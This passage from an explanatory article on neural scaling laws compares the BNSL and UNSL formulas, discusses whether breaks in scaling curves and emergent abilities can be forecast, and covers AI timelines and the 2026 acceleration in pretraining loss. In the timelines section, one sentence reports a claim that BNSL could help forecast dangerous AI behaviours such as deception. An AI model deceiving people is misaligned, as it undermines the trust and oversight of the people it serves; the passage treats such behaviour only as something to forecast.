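Caballero and colleagues then build in several facts about how training behaves. Some terms depend on one input alone, because a model with too little data stays limited however large it becomes. Others impose a ceiling, such as the error of random guessing, by combining an error R with a limit L as 1/(1/R + 1/L). With L = 1, an error of 0.1 stays near its original value, at 0.09, but an error of 10 becomes 0.91. The complete formula is

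y = a₀ + 1/(1/(G + 1/(V + 1/a₁)) + 1/a₂)

Here G is the error that ordinary learning reduces, and 1/(V + 1/a₁) is the error added by overfitting to the training data. This added error cannot exceed a₁. The constant a₂ is the ceiling set by the performance metric, and a₀ is the floor. G and V are built from multi-input versions of BNSL, with added terms for settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that hurt performance when they are too high.

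UNSL had the lowest extrapolation error on 14 of 23 image tasks (60.87%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89%). These shares look similar to BNSL's in 2022, but three of the five competing formulas were simplified versions of UNSL. The other two came from other groups, and neither had the lowest error on any task. The UNSL paper appeared in the same month as Bryant and Liu's, and neither paper tests the other's formula.

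The simplified versions are more informative than the win shares because, given enough breaks, they can all approximate the same curves as UNSL and differ only in how much of the structure is built in. The table gives their RMSLE on data where model size, dataset size and amount of training all vary.

| Formula | Birds 200 | ImageNet | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSL extended to several inputs | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
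| with single-input limits and a floor | 0.065 | 0.034 | 0.020 |
| with ceilings and harmful settings as well | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| UNSL, with overfitting as well | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Each addition improves the forecasts, although the first gain in the language column disappears when rounded. Four formulas that can all fit anything can still differ by a factor of two or more in how well they extrapolate, so that ability alone is not enough to reject a formula. But the direct extension of BNSL, which has the least built-in structure, comes last in every column. The BNSL group's own experiment therefore supports its critics' view that a flexible formula needs constraints to forecast well.

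The pattern is less consistent when only two quantities vary. The simplest version had a lower error than UNSL for one mixer on Birds 200 (0.014 compared with 0.026), but a much higher error for a recurrent language model on common-sense questions (0.265 compared with 0.012).

### A test on robot models

The RoboJEPA study by Zholus and colleagues independently tested both formulas. It compared four candidate scaling laws for the group's own models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot acts. The group fitted each law to the best results at each compute budget from models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results of models with 4 and 8 billion. One set of test scenes came from a real robot (DROID) and the other from a simulator (RoboCasa).

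| Formula | DROID error (×10⁻³) | RoboCasa error (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor (M2) | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Power law with a drifting exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| BNSL, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSL, one break | 1.4 | 5.7 |

BNSL's error was half of M2's on both sets of scenes, which is direct evidence that allowing a break improved a forecast for larger models. But the absolute differences are small. The predicted quantity has a floor of about 0.2 on DROID, so even M2 was off by no more than about 1%.

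The most accurate formula was

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

where C is compute, L is the prediction error and E is the floor. On logarithmic axes L − E follows a parabola, so the curve bends a little everywhere and has no particular breaking point. With the constants fitted to DROID, the slope goes from about −0.14 at the smallest compute budget in the study to −0.53 at the largest. A BNSL with one wide break can imitate part of such a bend, but its slope eventually settles, while the parabola keeps getting steeper. The formula also needs only four constants, compared with BNSL's six.

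The formula is unlikely to be a general law. With the same constants, it implies that below about 10¹⁸ operations, more compute would make the model worse. Zholus and colleagues also chose it because it best predicted the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so those models no longer test it independently.

UNSL did worse than BNSL on both sets of scenes, and worse than M2 on RoboCasa. Compute was the only input, so most of the structure that helps UNSL handle several inputs did not apply.

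## Whether a break can be predicted: emergent capabilities and AI timelines

A fit can include a break only if the fitted points contain some trace of it. Critics of BNSL therefore object that the formula cannot predict when the next break will come. Caballero replies that it can if the break is gradual and there are very many training runs to average, but not if the break is sharp. Experiments on two small tasks support this reply, although the size of even a gradual break is hard to predict from early points.

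### Four-digit addition

Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer, with one block of layers, to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size, which was feasible because each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The break comes at about 415 examples, where the curve passes from one power law to a much steeper one. BNSL extrapolated the curve accurately only when the fitted points extended to at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break.

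To find out how much of this requirement was due to noise, they replaced the measured points with exact values calculated from the fitted formula. The extrapolation then worked once the points reached 415 examples, so noise had raised the requirement from 415 to 720, even with 1,000 runs per point. The points still had to reach the break without any noise, even though the test favored BNSL because the simulated curve followed it by construction.

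In principle, exact values from any part of a curve with a known formula should be enough to determine the formula's constants. The limit at 415 probably arises because a sharp break has too little effect on the values at smaller sizes for a numerical fitting routine to use. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that is too far beyond the largest fitted point.

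### How early a break becomes visible

The formula itself shows how faint the trace is. With a = 0 and one break, dividing BNSL by its first power law leaves

(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

This ratio is close to 1 well before the break and falls as x approaches d. The table uses the same values as the earlier worked curve, c₁ = 0.4 and d = 10,000, and shows the number of training examples at which the curve has dropped 1% or 0.1% below its first power law.

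| Break width f | 1% below | 0.1% below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 5,700 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 8,800 | 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 9,800 | 8,600 |

When f = 1, the curve deviates by 1% from the power law before the break at about 2.5% of the way to the break. When f = 0.25, it doesn't deviate by that much until about 57% of the way, and for the sharpest break in the table, it doesn't until 98%.

Averaging more runs makes a break detectable earlier, but the gains are slow. If single runs scatter by 10%, averaging 400 of them reduces the uncertainty to 0.5%, just enough to notice a 1% departure from the first power law. Noticing a 0.1% departure takes 40,000 runs. With f = 0.25, that hundredfold increase only moves the first visible sign from 5,700 examples to 3,200. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the forecaster already knows the first power law exactly. In practice, the forecaster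 has to estimate it from the same points, and a slightly different slope can hide a slight bend.

Noticing a bend is also easier than predicting where it leads. Far below the break, the logarithm of the ratio is approximately −c₁·f·(x/d)^(1/f). The early points can therefore reveal f and the combination c₁/d^(1/f), but they can't separate the size of the break from its position. Suppose f = 1 and compare three breaks:

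| Change in steepness c₁ | Position d | Drop below first power law at 254 examples | Error at 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 1.0% | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 20,000 | 1.0% | 0.011 |

The three curves are within about 4% of each other at 5,000 examples, but their errors at a million examples differ by a factor of eight. A gradual break shows early that the curve is bending, but a forecaster needs precise measurements or points much nearer the break to predict how far it will bend.

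### Sparse parity

In their 2026 paper on UNSL, Caballero and colleagues repeated the exercise with two quantities varying at once. In the task, sparse parity, a network receives 40 binary digits and has to learn whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even. The input does not mark those positions, and there are 91,390 ways to choose four out of 40. Knowing only three of the four does not reduce the error. For the first few hundred training steps, neither the error nor the loss visibly improves.

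The group varied the width of the network and the number of training steps, and averaged more than 100 runs per point. UNSL extrapolated the measured results accurately. In a noiseless simulation, much as with addition, predicting beyond a break required the fitted points to extend sufficiently close to it. The paper does not quantify how close is sufficient. In a separate test, the group varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and found that a small number could be enough. The location of the points seems to matter more than their number.

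This leaves some room for forecasts that take little compute. With two inputs, a break is a line across the plane of model size and training steps, and the requirement concerns the shortest distance to that line. Small networks trained for a long time might reach the line without much compute and help locate the part that matters for large networks. This works only if the line has the shape that UNSL assumes.

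### Emergent capabilities

Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The BNSL paper uses the word much more broadly, for any scaling curve with at least one break. By that definition, almost every plot in the paper shows emergence, even where the bend is gentle and unsurprising.

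Wei's definition makes emergence unpredictable from small models more or less by stipulation, while many curves that are emergent under the BNSL definition are easy to extrapolate. More usefully, the BNSL account separates the size of a change (c) from its width (f). Curves are hard to extrapolate when c is large and f is small, and the paper's main example is four-digit addition.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the abruptness often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each tenfold increase in scale halves the error per token, and errors on different tokens are independent, the scores are:

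| Scale | Error per token | Error on whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

The error per token follows a plain power law. The error on whole answers starts almost flat and later falls at nearly the same rate as the error per token, so the scoring rule alone produces a break. Anyone who measures the error per token can extrapolate its power law and calculate the error on whole answers from it, without having to predict a break.

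This argument does not cover sparse parity, where the loss itself stays flat even though it is a continuous measure that gives partial credit. Boaz Barak and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments Caballero's group built on, found that training steadily strengthens the network's response to the right digits long before the loss moves. A forecaster who knew to measure that response would have a smoother curve to extend, but on a new task they may not know what to measure.

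More recent work looks for measures that change early on practical tasks. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) proposes three scaling laws for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a model must write a solution rather than choose one from a list. The laws use results from models trained with less compute to predict pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for the model trained with the most. The first law uses compute, the second uses parameters and training tokens, and the third uses the probability a model assigns to a known correct solution.

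Allowing many attempts per problem (a large k) can reveal progress that a single attempt would miss. If training raises the chance of success on one attempt from 0.01% to 0.1%, a test with one attempt per problem will probably miss the improvement. With 1,000 independent attempts per problem, the same improvement raises the pass rate from about 10% to 63%.

Other results show that the link between loss and ability is fragile. In Hu and colleagues' tests, errors grew about fourfold on unfamiliar model families. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of o3's gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

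Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, whose group published the 2020 scaling laws, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A fit to pretraining scale alone would therefore have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, no matter how many breaks it allowed.

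### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks. No well-known timeline is based on a BNSL fit. In their 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues claim only that BNSL could help forecast new capabilities such as reasoning and dangerous behaviours such as deception. They add that organisations with more compute can measure more points, and so may be able to forecast further ahead than universities.

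To get from BNSL to a date for AGI, a forecaster would need a scaling curve for the abilities in question, a level on that curve that counts as AGI, and a prediction of when developers will reach the required scale. The forecaster would also have to assume that no sharp break lies between the largest measured model and that level. The addition experiment gives little reason to think anyone could check this assumption in advance.

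Most trend forecasts avoid these steps by plotting performance against time, but a trend over time depends on how fast compute grows as well as on the scaling curve. Suppose loss follows y = a + b·x^(−c), and compute x grows by a factor G each year. The part of the loss above the floor is then multiplied by G^(−c) each year, so its rate of decline depends on both c, which describes how models learn, and G, which depends on budgets, chip supply and company decisions. If G rises from 1.2 to 3.6, the loss falls about seven times as fast at any given level, even though the scaling curve has no break.

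Better methods also change the trend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. A scaling curve holds data quality and model design fixed, while a trend over several years mixes improvements in both with growth in scale.

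### The faster fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI recently provided a test case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity, which is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

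METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, then looked for a change in the trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a fixed power law with a floor, the loss should instead fall more and more slowly when compute grows by a constant factor each year.

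A fit to the data from 2022 to 2025 could have estimated the old rate and its uncertainty. Extended nine months past February 2026, it would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, while the later line gives 0.117. BNSL would probably have done no better. Don't Worry About the Vase's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A nearly flat stretch like this has no bend that a fitting routine could use to estimate a later break.

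GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was unusually large, and its loss was already close to that of the later GPT-5.5. It looks like an outlier in a flat trend when loss is plotted by release date, but a plot against training compute might have shown that larger models were still improving. Raschka would like to see that plot, which would be much closer to a scaling curve.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no break in the scaling curve. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account the company solved its problems, applied the accumulated improvements and used compute that had become available in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established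 one. If it is right, someone who knew OpenAI's plans could have predicted the change better than any curve fitted to its past losses.

Part of the change may also come from measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. It adds that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11% even when the model predicts the text equally well. Without a correction, such a switch would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later fall in loss look more sudden.

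Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have been a forecast of abilities. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Testing a trend for a breakpoint

Two connected lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they have more constants. A reader raises this objection in the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A fair test has to penalize the extra constants or check predictions on new data.

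Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does both. For its piecewise fit, it chooses between one line and two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty of ln(n) per fitted constant, where n is the number of data points. A breakpoint adds two constants, its date and the new slope. With a dozen points, the breakpoint must therefore reduce the total squared error by about a third for the BIC to favor it.

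Epoch compared this fit with seven other kinds of curve, including a single line, an exponential and a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each one to the data up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated this. Progress had accelerated on a general index of capabilities, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics results. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

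On the three accelerating measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate, and it describes its ranking of the curves as approximate rather than a formal statistical test. The two-line method also requires knowing which models are reasoning models. It can identify this acceleration in hindsight but could not have predicted it, because nobody could have fitted the second line before reasoning models existed.

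Even a well-supported breakpoint may combine different events. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blog thread begun in 2024, splits Epoch's general index by company. The best models across the industry began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but this speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of improvement did not roughly double until late 2025. The blogger, nostalgebraist, suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, a breakpoint fitted to the industry's best models gives the date of the change at whichever company was leading, and a second breakpoint need not mean that the underlying technology has accelerated again.
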